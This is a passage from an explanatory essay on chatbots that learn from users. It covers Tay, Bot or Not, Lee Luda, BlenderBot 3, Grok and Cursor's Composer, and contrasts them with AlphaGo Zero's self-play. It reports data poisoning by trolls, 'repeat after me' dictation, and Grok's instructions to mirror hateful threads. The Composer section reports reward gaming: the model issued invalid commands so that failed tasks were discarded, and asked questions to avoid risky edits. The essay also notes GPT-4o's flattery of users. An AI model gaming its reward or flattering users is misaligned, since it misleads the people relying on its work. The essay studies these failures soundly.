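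His evidence is also thin, since he shows only one matching pair and leaves readers to look for the rest. A user could also have pasted the old tweet into a conversation with Tay that day. But the explanation accounts for the Holocaust reply at least as well as poisoning does. People had been denying the Holocaust online for years before March 2016, so Tay could have picked up the sentence without 4chan. The Gervais reply could also be a bad combination of harmless material. Thomas thought it looked like a stock sentence pattern that Tay had filled with loosely related ideas (Hitler, totalitarianism, atheism).

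### XiaoIce as a clue

Microsoft had an earlier chatbot in China, XiaoIce, and did publish how it works. Lee presented Tay as a test of whether a bot like XiaoIce would appeal to people in a very different culture, and Neff and Nagy state that the two shared technology. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the system as it stood two years after Tay, so it is only indirect evidence of how Tay worked.

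XiaoIce first rewrites the user's message to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. It then collects possible replies in three ways. It searches a database of messages paired with replies for up to 400 replies to similar messages. A neural network generates up to 20 more, word by word. A second search finds up to 400 relevant sentences from public lectures and news stories.

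A trained formula ranks these candidates, and XiaoIce picks at random from those that score above a threshold. To train the formula, people labelled replies in 50,000 dialogues as 0, 1 or 2, where 0 meant the reply would probably end the conversation and 2 meant it would drive the conversation forward. If no candidate is good enough, or if the user's message contains improper content, XiaoIce uses a line that editors wrote in advance.

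Much of the quality of XiaoIce's replies came from searching the paired database. When judges rated replies on the same scale of 0 to 2, the neural network alone averaged 0.40, the search alone 0.87, and the two together 1.09. XiaoIce mostly retrieved existing replies and only sometimes generated new ones. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay early on, similarly called it "a search engine". Nobody has confirmed who the commenter was.

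The pairs in the database came from social networks, forums, news comments and XiaoIce's own chats. By 2018, XiaoIce took 70% of its replies from its past conversations. It therefore did learn from its users, mainly by storing its conversations with them, although the neural network also trained on the same pairs.

If Tay had a similar design, all three explanations would fit. Tay could have answered a question about the Holocaust with a stranger's comment that Microsoft had collected before launch. It could also have repeated a user's abusive message once that message was in the database. And "repeat after me" could have been a separate hand-written skill, since keywords trigger some of XiaoIce's skills.

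Whether users could have poisoned such a system within 16 hours depends on how quickly it stored new conversations. If they went into the database at once, the system could have used a troll's morning message as a reply that afternoon. If engineers filtered them first and added them in batches, little or nothing from March 23 would have been in use before Microsoft shut Tay down. In the first case, Microsoft could have deleted the day's entries, as IBM deleted Watson's slang dictionary, but that would not have undone their effect on any neural network already trained on them.

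### Why XiaoIce behaved better

When Tay launched, XiaoIce had been in use for almost two years and had about 40 million users, by Microsoft's count. According to Santa Clara University, some coverage called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" chatbot. Neff and Nagy go further and write that "the same code" was sociable in China and became a racist sociopath in front of American internet users. That would make Twitter the cause, but they had not seen the code, and the two cases differed in many ways besides their users.

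First, XiaoIce learned from curated data. Zhou and colleagues describe filters that remove inappropriate content, personal information and any reply that does not suit XiaoIce's character. To choose that character, the team collected the conversations of millions of users and labelled each user as desirable or not, partly by whether the person swore or bullied. Most of the desirable users were young women, so the team designed XiaoIce as an 18-year-old girl. Microsoft said that it had filtered Tay's data too, but we don't know whether it did so as thoroughly.

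Second, the two bots had different audiences. Neff and Nagy describe the Chinese networks as less public than Twitter, where harassment was already a well-known problem and a troll could show everyone what he had made a bot say. A Chinese user who got XiaoIce to say something vile had fewer people to impress.

Chinese censorship must have mattered as well. Fortune (2016) reported in November that Microsoft had put filters on a range of topics in XiaoIce, without specifying which. A bot that doesn't discuss politics has fewer chances to say something terrible about it. XiaoIce and Tay differed in so many ways that the comparison can't show how much any one difference contributed. It does show that a chatbot can learn from an enormous number of people and stay popular, provided that somebody selects what it learns.

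### A failure of design

Yampolskiy told the website TechRepublic that Tay's behaviour was understandable, because the bot was copying deliberately offensive users and Microsoft had not given it an understanding of what is inappropriate. He had the same complaint about Watson and the Urban Dictionary. His point about the missing understanding holds up better than his point about copying, because it does not depend on how Tay worked. Dictated text, old forum comments and newly learned insults all reached the public because Tay had nothing that could recognise them as unacceptable.

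Microsoft had given Tay a list of dangerous topics, as the canned answers on Garner and Gamergate show, but such a list only covers subjects that somebody thought of. Merity was surprised that Tay apparently had no filter for swearing, and he believed that one would have caught most of the worst cases. A filter would certainly have stopped some of the dictated slurs, but it would have missed "It was made up", because those words are vile only as an answer to that question.

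Caroline Sinders, a designer, held Microsoft responsible. In a passage that Neff and Nagy quote, she calls a bot that people can teach to be racist "a design flaw" and criticises the company for releasing it on a platform with a long history of harassment, especially of women. After Tay insulted her, Quinn similarly wrote that designers should ask how somebody could use their product to hurt people. Sinders assumes that users taught Tay its racism, but her argument applies equally if they dictated it, because anyone can predict that strangers on Twitter will abuse a feature that publishes their words under a company's name.

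Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, to learn how people thought about it. They found two common views. Some people saw Tay as a victim that had merely reflected humanity's dark side, while others saw it as a threat, with many references to the film *Terminator*. Neff and Nagy reject both views, because the first puts all the blame on users and the second treats the technology as beyond anyone's control. They argue that Tay's behaviour came from its designers, its users and the program together, which they call "symbiotic agency". The tweets are good evidence of what the public believed but no evidence of how Tay worked, which Neff and Nagy say they did not set out to explain.

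Microsoft seems to have drawn a similar lesson about design. In December 2016 it released Zo, a chatbot that avoided sensitive topics. In an early assessment included in the AI Incident Database, Mehedi Hassan of MSPowerUser called Zo "a censored Tay" or an English version of XiaoIce, and found it good at normal conversation. Zo never failed on Tay's scale, but in July 2017 BuzzFeed reported that it had called the Quran "very violent" in reply to a question about health care. Because the question was harmless, a filter that checked only the user's messages would have found nothing to block.

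### What the logs could settle

Microsoft could probably resolve the argument in an afternoon by checking whether the text of each offensive tweet appeared in the message just before it, in the data from before launch, or only in messages that other users had sent since launch. A match with the preceding message would mean that the user had dictated the tweet, and a match with the pre-launch data would support Merity. Abuse that Tay had learned would mostly resemble the other users' messages, and would become more common during the day in conversations with people who had not asked for it.

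Without the logs, dictation is the best-supported explanation for many of the worst tweets, because anyone who opened those threads could see the command. It doesn't explain the rest, which could have come from poisoning or bad original data. The public evidence favours poisoning less strongly than the popularity of that explanation suggests. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a university teaching case, still introduces Tay as a bot that would ideally learn from its conversations and become smarter. Microsoft did hope for that, but nobody has shown that Tay had learned anything from Twitter by the time it went offline.

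Tay is good evidence that a company should not let strangers publish through its chatbot without checking the output. But Tay may not have been learning at the time, so it is poor evidence that human conversation corrupts a learning system. Later experiments that recreated the attack on chatbots that do learn from their users are a much better test of that claim.

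## Later chatbots that learned from or echoed their users

Microsoft never showed where the words of Tay's users ended up, but for several other chatbots the developer or a regulator has said more. For these, we can ask what people supplied, whether it went into a data store, the context or the weights, what went wrong, and who traced the cause.

One of these chatbots is older than Tay. In 2014 Anthony Garvan made Bot or Not, a game in which players chatted with a random partner and guessed whether it was another player or a bot. The bot picked up phrases from its conversations and reused them in later ones. After the game became popular on Reddit, Garvan tried it himself. He typed "Hi!" and the bot replied with a racial slur.

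Garvan told the story in an essay the week Tay failed, and a Washington Post article republished by NDTV summarises it. Reading comments about his game, he found that some players had worked out how the bot got its phrases. A "handful of people" had then sent it large numbers of racist messages. This is a clear case of data poisoning, reported by the person who built the bot and could look inside it.

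The bot apparently stored the phrases, so Garvan could repair it much as IBM repaired Watson. He removed the slurs and changed the game to tease anyone who tried to put them back. According to the article, this fixed the problem "at least partially".

The attack's success on "Hi!" is a little surprising, because a greeting must be one of the most common messages in such a game, and common prompts should be the hardest to poison. Perhaps the spammers sent more messages than everyone else, or the bot didn't account for how often people had used a phrase. Garvan's bot went wrong because a few people set out to spoil it, but he drew a broader lesson, that people in machine learning forget that data come from a "deeply flawed world".

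### Lee Luda

Lee Luda is a better example of how ordinary input can cause trouble. Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup, released the chatbot in late 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old college student. It drew more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month. In early January 2021, users complained that it made vulgar, racist and homophobic remarks and insulted disabled people.

Scatter Lab had built Luda from private messages. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, two of the company's other apps, Text At and Science of Love, had collected conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular messaging service in South Korea. The company trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people. It also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, and programmed Luda to reply by choosing one of them.

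So the input went into both the model's weights and a store of messages, and the replies users read came from the store. If Luda only sent stored messages, a real woman had once written each offensive reply, probably to a friend or partner. She had no idea that a chatbot would repeat her, and she wasn't trying to attack one. Some of the messages may have been bigoted when they were written. Others may have been harmless until Luda used them to answer the wrong question. For example, "I can't stand them" is harmless when it's about noisy neighbours but bigoted as a reply to a question about a minority.

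Scatter Lab selected its data by the sender's age and sex, and the Future of Privacy Forum mentions no selection by content. But the XiaoIce team had also considered whether users swore or bullied.

This explanation of the insults is an inference from the design. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated Scatter Lab over privacy, not over why the bot was rude. It found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses before training. The apps' terms mentioned "New Service Development", but the commission decided that this was not consent, because nobody reading it could have expected a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also posted models on the code-sharing site GitHub along with 1,431 messages, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations.

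On April 28, 2021, the commission ruled that the company had broken the country's privacy law in eight ways. It imposed a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million won, as Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reported. The total was about US$92,900, or roughly 15 cents for each person whose messages the company had used. The commission's chairman said that even experts had disagreed about the case.

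A profanity filter would not have solved the privacy problem, because it would let through a polite message containing somebody's address, which still should not reach a stranger.

### BlenderBot 3

Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 to learn from the public. It was a language model with 175 billion weights that could search the internet and keep long-term memories of its users. Adults in the United States could chat with it on a website and rate each reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They had to agree not to deliberately provoke it into making offensive statements.

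Within days of its release in 2022, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 had claimed that Donald Trump was still president and repeated antisemitic stereotypes, as Information Age reported. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies "painful" to see. In an update to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), she wrote that the company had collected 70,000 conversations and would use them to improve the bot. Meta had therefore probably not yet trained the bot on its conversations with the public when it made these remarks. The remarks could have come from its original training data, a web search, or what the user had just typed.

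Pineau also reported that a quarter of participants had given feedback, covering 260,000 of the bot's messages, and that users had flagged 0.11% of its replies as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off topic. In the original announcement, the inappropriate share was 0.16%.

These figures greatly understated how often the bot was offensive. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. Users had flagged about 0.1% of the bot's replies as inappropriate. When Meta's researchers paid crowdworkers to judge a sample, with three people voting on each message, the figure was 1.1%, which would be about 30,000 replies in all. Most users never clicked thumbs up or down, so many bad replies went unreported. The flags themselves were also unreliable, since the crowdworkers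 rated 46% of the flagged replies as good.

Crowdworkers judged 10.3% of users' messages inappropriate, more than nine times the bot's rate. The researchers called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. About a quarter of the conversations met that definition. In those, 23% of users' messages and 2.4% of the bot's were inappropriate, compared with 4.8% and 0.59% in the rest.

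Xu and colleagues conclude that most of the unsafe replies came from conversations where users goaded the bot or were abusive themselves. Their figures narrowly support this. Multiplying the rates by the number of replies gives about 19,000 inappropriate replies in adversarial conversations and 12,000 in ordinary ones, so removing every adversarial conversation would still have left more than a third of the inappropriate replies. These counts include only replies that got past the bot's safety filter, which replaced anything it caught with a stock answer.

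Meta then trained a model on what the public had typed, as people often assume Microsoft did with Tay. Meta used a smaller version of the bot, with three billion weights, and measured the share of its replies that a reward model rated good. Adding all the human messages to the training data lowered this share from 83.3% to 79.0%. Using the bot's own replies instead, sorted into good and bad by the reward model, raised it to 90.4%.

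This is direct evidence that learning from unselected conversation makes a chatbot worse and that selection can reverse the effect, but it is weaker than it looks. The human messages were only part of the training mix, and the score covers dullness and irrelevance as well as abuse, so it doesn't show whether the model became more offensive. A bot that learns from the human side of a conversation also learns to talk like a user, which can lower its score even if every user is pleasant. In the successful version, the same reward model selected the examples and scored the results. For the full-sized model, Meta relied on human judges, who rated 94.4% of the retrained bot's replies good, up from 85.3%.

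### Grok

A chatbot can repeat its users' offensive text without learning from it. In 2015 Coca-Cola ran a Twitter campaign that automatically turned mean tweets into cute pictures made of text. Staff at the website Gawker set up an account that tweeted passages of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* with the campaign's hashtag, and Coca-Cola republished several of them. The campaign involved no training, so the company only had to switch it off.

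On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI stopped its replies that evening and published an explanation at the end of the week, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

According to xAI, an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 accidentally restored old instructions to the text that Grok received with each post it had to answer. xAI's engineers ran experiments, including ablations (removing parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes), and narrowed the cause down to three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's "tone, context and language" and reflect them in its reply. The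 third told it to answer "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

When a user tagged Grok in a thread full of hate speech, the thread became part of its context. Language models already tend to match their context, and a faulty update, live for 16 hours, included instructions for Grok to do so. xAI wrote that these instructions led Grok to prioritize matching earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

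On this account, the fault lay in Grok's instructions and context, and users did not corrupt its weights. xAI fixed the fault by deleting the old code, reorganising the surrounding system and publishing the new instructions. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the company as saying that the update was "independent of the underlying language model".

That phrase describes the change accurately, but it doesn't mean the model played no part. Instructions to match the tone of a thread don't contain the name MechaHitler or any praise of Hitler. Grok could produce such material only because of its training, and the same three passages might have done less damage with a different model. Engadget also reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. Echoing may not explain those, though the instruction about giving offence might.

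xAI had at first sounded as if the trouble lay in training. Its statement on July 8 said that it was "training only truth-seeking" and that X's users helped it to "update the model", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. The later explanation is far more detailed and deserves more weight, because engineers had tested it. But the passages that Engadget quotes don't include the results, so outsiders have to take xAI's word for them.

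### What companies do with conversations now

Most large chatbot companies train on what people type. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to use consumers' chats for training by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some developers keep the data indefinitely.

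The researchers collected these policies in May 2025, but their finding fits Anthropic's policy from that autumn better than its policy in May. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that the company had previously trained on chats only if users opted in, but from September 25 could do so unless they opted out.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents training on users' chats as the users' choice. Existing users had until October 8 to accept the new terms and decide whether to allow it. After that, they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. If they allowed training, the company would keep their data for five years, up from 30 days. The change applied to new and resumed chats, but not to those of business customers, and Anthropic promised not to use deleted conversations in future training.

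OpenAI has similar rules. Its *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' data by default. If somebody who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, an exception that users could easily miss.

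In 2026 Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. His *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that all five companies now train on consumer chats by default and allow staff or contractors to read some of them. At least two let a single feedback click override an opt-out.

These policies set out what a company may do with a conversation, but not what share of chats ends up in training, which could be nearly all of them or one in a million. They also don't specify who or what selects the chats, or whether the company trains the model to imitate users' words or only uses those words to work out which replies people liked. King and colleagues criticize such policies more generally for leaving out essential information.

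*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, September 2025) says that most language model providers train on fixed datasets or labels from paid workers and release a new model every few months. GitHub, the code-hosting company, describes a faster version of this process for the model that suggests edits in its Copilot programming assistant. The company trains dozens of candidates a month, uses other language models to filter out poor examples, and puts each candidate through automated tests, use by its own staff and a comparison test among real customers.

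A chatbot retrained in batches can't pick up abuse from users as they talk to it, which is the popular account of what happened to Tay. Training in batches also gives the company time to look for coordinated abuse, though it may not do so.

### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, a code editor, is an exception to the slow schedule. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit as they type, and the programmer can press a key to accept it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains it by reinforcement learning on which suggestions people accept, and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

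Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Training for this reward teaches the model to make a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

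The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could test and release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

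Cursor learns from its users much faster than most chatbots do but has apparently had no failure like Tay's, probably largely because of the form of the input. Users react to code the model wrote, and training makes that code more or less likely, so a troll can't simply dictate a sentence for the model to learn. He would have to accept bad suggestions repeatedly, in his own editor and without an audience, and his clicks would be a tiny part of the total.

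Composer did pick up bad habits, but they came from mistakes in the scoring, not from anything users did wrong. The engineers had been discarding any example in which the model issued an invalid command, for instance when trying to read a file. Composer was penalised for failed tasks but not for discarded ones, so training favoured invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. In another case, the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it started asking clarifying questions to avoid risky ones. The rate of editing fell sharply until the engineers changed the reward. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when an update that made more use of people's ratings caused GPT-4o to flatter users.

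### Memories of users

Many chatbots now keep memories, as BlenderBot 3 did in 2022. They save details such as a user's name, family or preferences and add them to the context of later conversations. This doesn't require changing the model's weights.

When a chatbot has memory, bad input can affect later conversations. A saved preference for abuse could affect every new chat, though only for that user, who could remove it by deleting the entry. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat neither uses nor creates memories, and OpenAI doesn't train on it.

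The separation between users isn't complete, because a company may train on conversations shaped by memories. Christakis points out that memories create new material for training and for human reviewers. He is concerned about confidentiality, especially when a chatbot accumulates someone's medical history over months. His comparison of policies and interfaces can't show whether memories also make chatbots less accurate or more sycophantic.

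### What case reports leave out

The evidence for these systems varies a good deal in who produced it.

| System | What people supplied | Where it went | What went wrong | Who traced the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot or Not | Chat messages | Store | Racist slurs | Its developer |
| Lee Luda | Private messages from other apps | Weights and store | Bigoted replies, misuse of personal data | A regulator, for the personal data only |
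| BlenderBot 3 | Chats and ratings | Context and memories, then the weights of later versions | False and antisemitic replies | Meta's researchers, in part |
| Grok | Posts on X | Context | Antisemitic posts | xAI |
| Composer | Reactions to its code | Weights | Broken commands, too few edits | Cursor's engineers |

In four of the five cases, the explanation comes from whoever built the system. The builders have the logs and can run experiments, but they also have reasons to prefer some explanations. A few old lines of code are a much less alarming cause than a model that learned to praise Hitler, and far easier to fix. The South Korean commission had no such interest, but it wasn't asked to explain the insults.

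The cases are also a poor sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often learning from users goes wrong. The AI Incident Database lists Lee Luda because something went wrong, and no comparable catalogue lists chatbots that learned from millions of people without upsetting anyone. Small failures get missed too. Garvan published his essay about Bot or Not about two years after he made the game, when Tay had made the subject newsworthy.

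Even when a chatbot's failures are well documented, there is usually no figure for how often they occurred. News stories about BlenderBot 3 quoted its worst remarks, but the rate came from Meta's own study, in which about one reply in 90 was inappropriate. No such figure seems to exist for Lee Luda or for Grok's 16 hours. Meta also released conversations from users who had consented, with identifying details removed, so other researchers can check its count, which nobody can do for Tay.

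## AlphaGo with and without human games

Of the chatbot cases, Meta's test of BlenderBot 3 comes closest to an experiment, but human text made up much of both models' training. To see what human input does, we need to compare a system that learned from it with one that had none. Google DeepMind made that comparison for the board game Go. It built a program that learned from people's games, then a stronger one that used no human games. This is probably the best evidence for the broad claim in Brett King's title, that AIs shouldn't learn from humans at all.

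In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰ possible games, a number with 360 digits. No computer can try them all, so a program has to guess which moves are worth examining and which player is ahead.

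### Learning from strong amateurs

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described the original AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They first trained a policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a board position. The training data consisted of 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on KGS, an online Go server, by very strong amateurs ranked 6 to 9 dan.

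The training worked much like next-word prediction, with the human's next move as the right answer. On positions kept out of training, the move the network ranked highest matched the human's 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the previous best from other research groups.

More accurate networks generally played better when they chose moves on their own, but speed mattered too. The 57.0% version averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. AlphaGo's match version was 55.4% accurate and took about 5 milliseconds. When each network was used in the full program, the slower one won only 5% of the games.

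### Improvement by self-play

The team then copied the policy network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. The network received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made the moves from won games more likely and the moves from lost games less likely, whether or not a human would have played them. After a day and about 1.3 million games, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the original.

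Self-play also supplied data for a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained it on the KGS games, but it memorised their results, and its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The problem was that there were too few human games, not that people had played them badly. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share a winner, so the 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games provided far fewer independent examples than their number suggests. The team therefore generated over 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as on the training positions.

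### The search

AlphaGo combined its networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations by running many simulated lines of play. At each position in a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+u(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that tried move *a* in position *s*. *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 30% that the search has tried 29 times gets the same bonus as an untried move with a probability of 1%. The search therefore starts with moves that strong players would consider, but gradually tries unlikely ones too.

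When a simulation reaches a position the search hasn't explored, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network estimates its value, and a small, fast policy plays the game out to the end. This policy predicts only 24.2% of human moves, but it takes two millionths of a second to choose each move. AlphaGo averages the two results, uses the average to update its estimate of every move on the path, and starts another simulation. When the search ends, it plays the move it has tried most often.

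In this search, the network that imitated people was better at choosing which moves to explore than the stronger network that had improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The value network, however, worked better when it was trained on self-play games by the stronger network.

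AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016, the month of Tay's failure, an improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. The program had begun by imitating amateurs, but its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to commentators, according to Hsu (2020) in *AI and Play, Part 2*. The move helped win the game and changed how people play.

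### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that started with random weights and used no human games. For any position, its single neural network outputs a list of move probabilities, **p**, and an estimate of the result, *v*, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win.

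To choose a move during training, the program runs 1,600 simulations guided by this network. For the first 30 moves of a game, it turns the number of times it tried each move into a new set of probabilities, **π**. Suppose the network gives move A 40% and move B 60%, but the simulations go well for A, and the search tries A 1,200 times and B 400 times. Then **π** is 75% for A and 25% for B. The program picks a move from **π**, continues to the end of the game, and records the winner as *z*, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. (Later in the game, **π** puts nearly all its weight on the most-tried move.)

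The search has thus corrected the network's first guess, and training moves the network towards the correction. It does so by reducing this loss:

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The $(z-v)^2$ term in the loss penalises wrong estimates of the winner. If the network gave a position a value of 0.4, the term is 0.36 when the player went on to win and 1.96 when the player lost.

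The term $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}$ is the loss that language models use, except that the right answer is the search's probabilities instead of the human's choice. In the example, this loss is about 0.82, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network changed its probabilities to 75% and 25%.

The term $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the weights, θ, multiplied by a small constant, c = 0.0001. It keeps the weights small, which discourages the network from memorising individual games.

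The improved network then guides the next search, which produces even better targets. This can work without outside examples because the rules keep adding information by determining exactly which position follows each move and who has won at the end.

DeepMind also curated AlphaGo Zero's training games, using match results to choose which network generated them. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and it began generating new training games only if it won more than 55%.

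AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself. DeepMind then matched it against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, under the same time limits as that match. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips against its opponent's 48.

That score alone doesn't show that human games had limited AlphaGo, because DeepMind had also changed the network's design. When it compared designs on the same data, a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

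### The same network, trained on people

To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the design, the team trained an identical network for three days on the KGS games to predict the moves people had played and the results of their games. They then tested both networks on a separate set of professional games and compared how well they played when using the same kind of search.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
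|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Better at first | Better within 24 hours |

The human-trained network was better at predicting people's moves but worse at playing. (The paper's manuscript also describes it as better at predicting the winner, but the manuscript's table of errors shows the opposite.) A larger self-taught network, which DeepMind trained for 40 days, was far stronger than any human but predicted 51.3% of the professionals' moves, a lower share than the human-trained network predicted.

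We should expect this from the two training targets. Like a language model, the imitator learns to match how often people make each choice, so training doesn't reward it for choosing a rarer move that wins more often, as self-play would.

But the experiment compares pure imitation with self-play, so it can't show that starting with human games makes a program weaker. The amounts of data also differed, since the imitation network had a fixed collection of games while the self-taught network had a constant supply of new ones.

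Another version, AlphaGo Master, comes closer to testing the effect of starting from human games. It had the same network design and reinforcement learning as AlphaGo Zero, but it learned from human games first and kept some hand-made features from earlier versions. It beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. The larger AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. Either the human games or the hand-made features may have caused part of that gap. Still, learning from amateurs first did not prevent Master from becoming much stronger than the best human players.

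Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who commented on the result in *Nature*, wrote that reinforcement-learning systems can perform "much better than those that rely on human expertise". For Go, this is fair if "rely on" means learning only by imitating people.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people already knew. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. After three hours of training, it was capturing stones greedily, as human beginners do, but it was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn early. The overlap suggests that most human knowledge of the game was sound, although it was incomplete and sometimes wrong.

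### Why a chatbot can't do the same

AlphaGo Zero needed the rules of Go to predict what follows a move and to decide who won. A chatbot has no reliable way to do the equivalent in a conversation. It can't calculate how a grieving user will take a joke the way a Go program can calculate the position after a move. It could ask a copy of itself to play the user, but the copy's reaction would only be a guess at the user's.

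Scoring the end of a conversation is harder still. Suppose two copies of a chatbot talk for an hour and both are abusive throughout. No rule of English makes one of them the loser. A company could reward the copy that keeps the conversation going longest, but insults can be a very good way to do that. People's ratings can be used as the score instead, which brings human input back into the training. Hsu makes the related point that games have winners and losers, while people in real life sometimes do best by not trying to win.

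A Go move that no person would play can be excellent, because the rules don't depend on how people play. In conversation, human behaviour supplies much of the standard as well as the examples. Words mean what people use them to mean, and a remark is rude because people find it so. A chatbot that developed its own language and manners in isolation would have failed at its task, however consistent they were.

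AlphaGo does not test the narrower claim about uncurated input either, because DeepMind selected its human games for skill. A Go program equivalent to Tay would have trained on anyone's games, including those of beginners and people losing on purpose to spoil the data. Self-play might well have repaired the damage, since bad moves lose games and training makes them rarer. A chatbot has no equivalent automatic penalty for abusive language.

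### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to extend the approach well beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that AI systems will learn mainly from what happens when they act, and that data from this experience will eventually dwarf the human data used in today's systems. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, describes the essay as an excerpt from a forthcoming book.

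Silver and Sutton list four ways such systems would differ from current ones. They would learn from long streams of experience rather than short exchanges, and act in an environment rather than only talk with people. Their rewards would come from that environment, not from "human prejudgement", and they would not plan and reason solely in human terms.

Rewards based on results address a real weakness of ratings. Someone who rates a diet plan by reading it judges how it sounds, while the patient's later health is evidence of whether it worked. A system that learns from results could discover a good plan that raters would have dismissed, much as AlphaGo found its 37th move.

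VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* fairly calls the essay "conceptual and forward-looking". The essay's example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. As *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, a formal language such as Lean provides an environment that grounds this learning. The checker serves the same purpose as the rules of Go, because it can verify each proof without human judgment. The example supports the essay's claim about the quantity of experience, but it comes from another field where results can be scored exactly,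 and people still wrote the initial proofs.

Outside such fields, somebody has to decide which results count. The patient's health could mean weight, blood pressure or how she feels, and a system that learned to improve one could harm another. Cursor's Composer also learned from results, and a scoring mistake taught it to issue invalid commands. Rewards based on real-world results can reduce the influence of raters' prejudices, but people's choices about what to measure still affect what the system learns.

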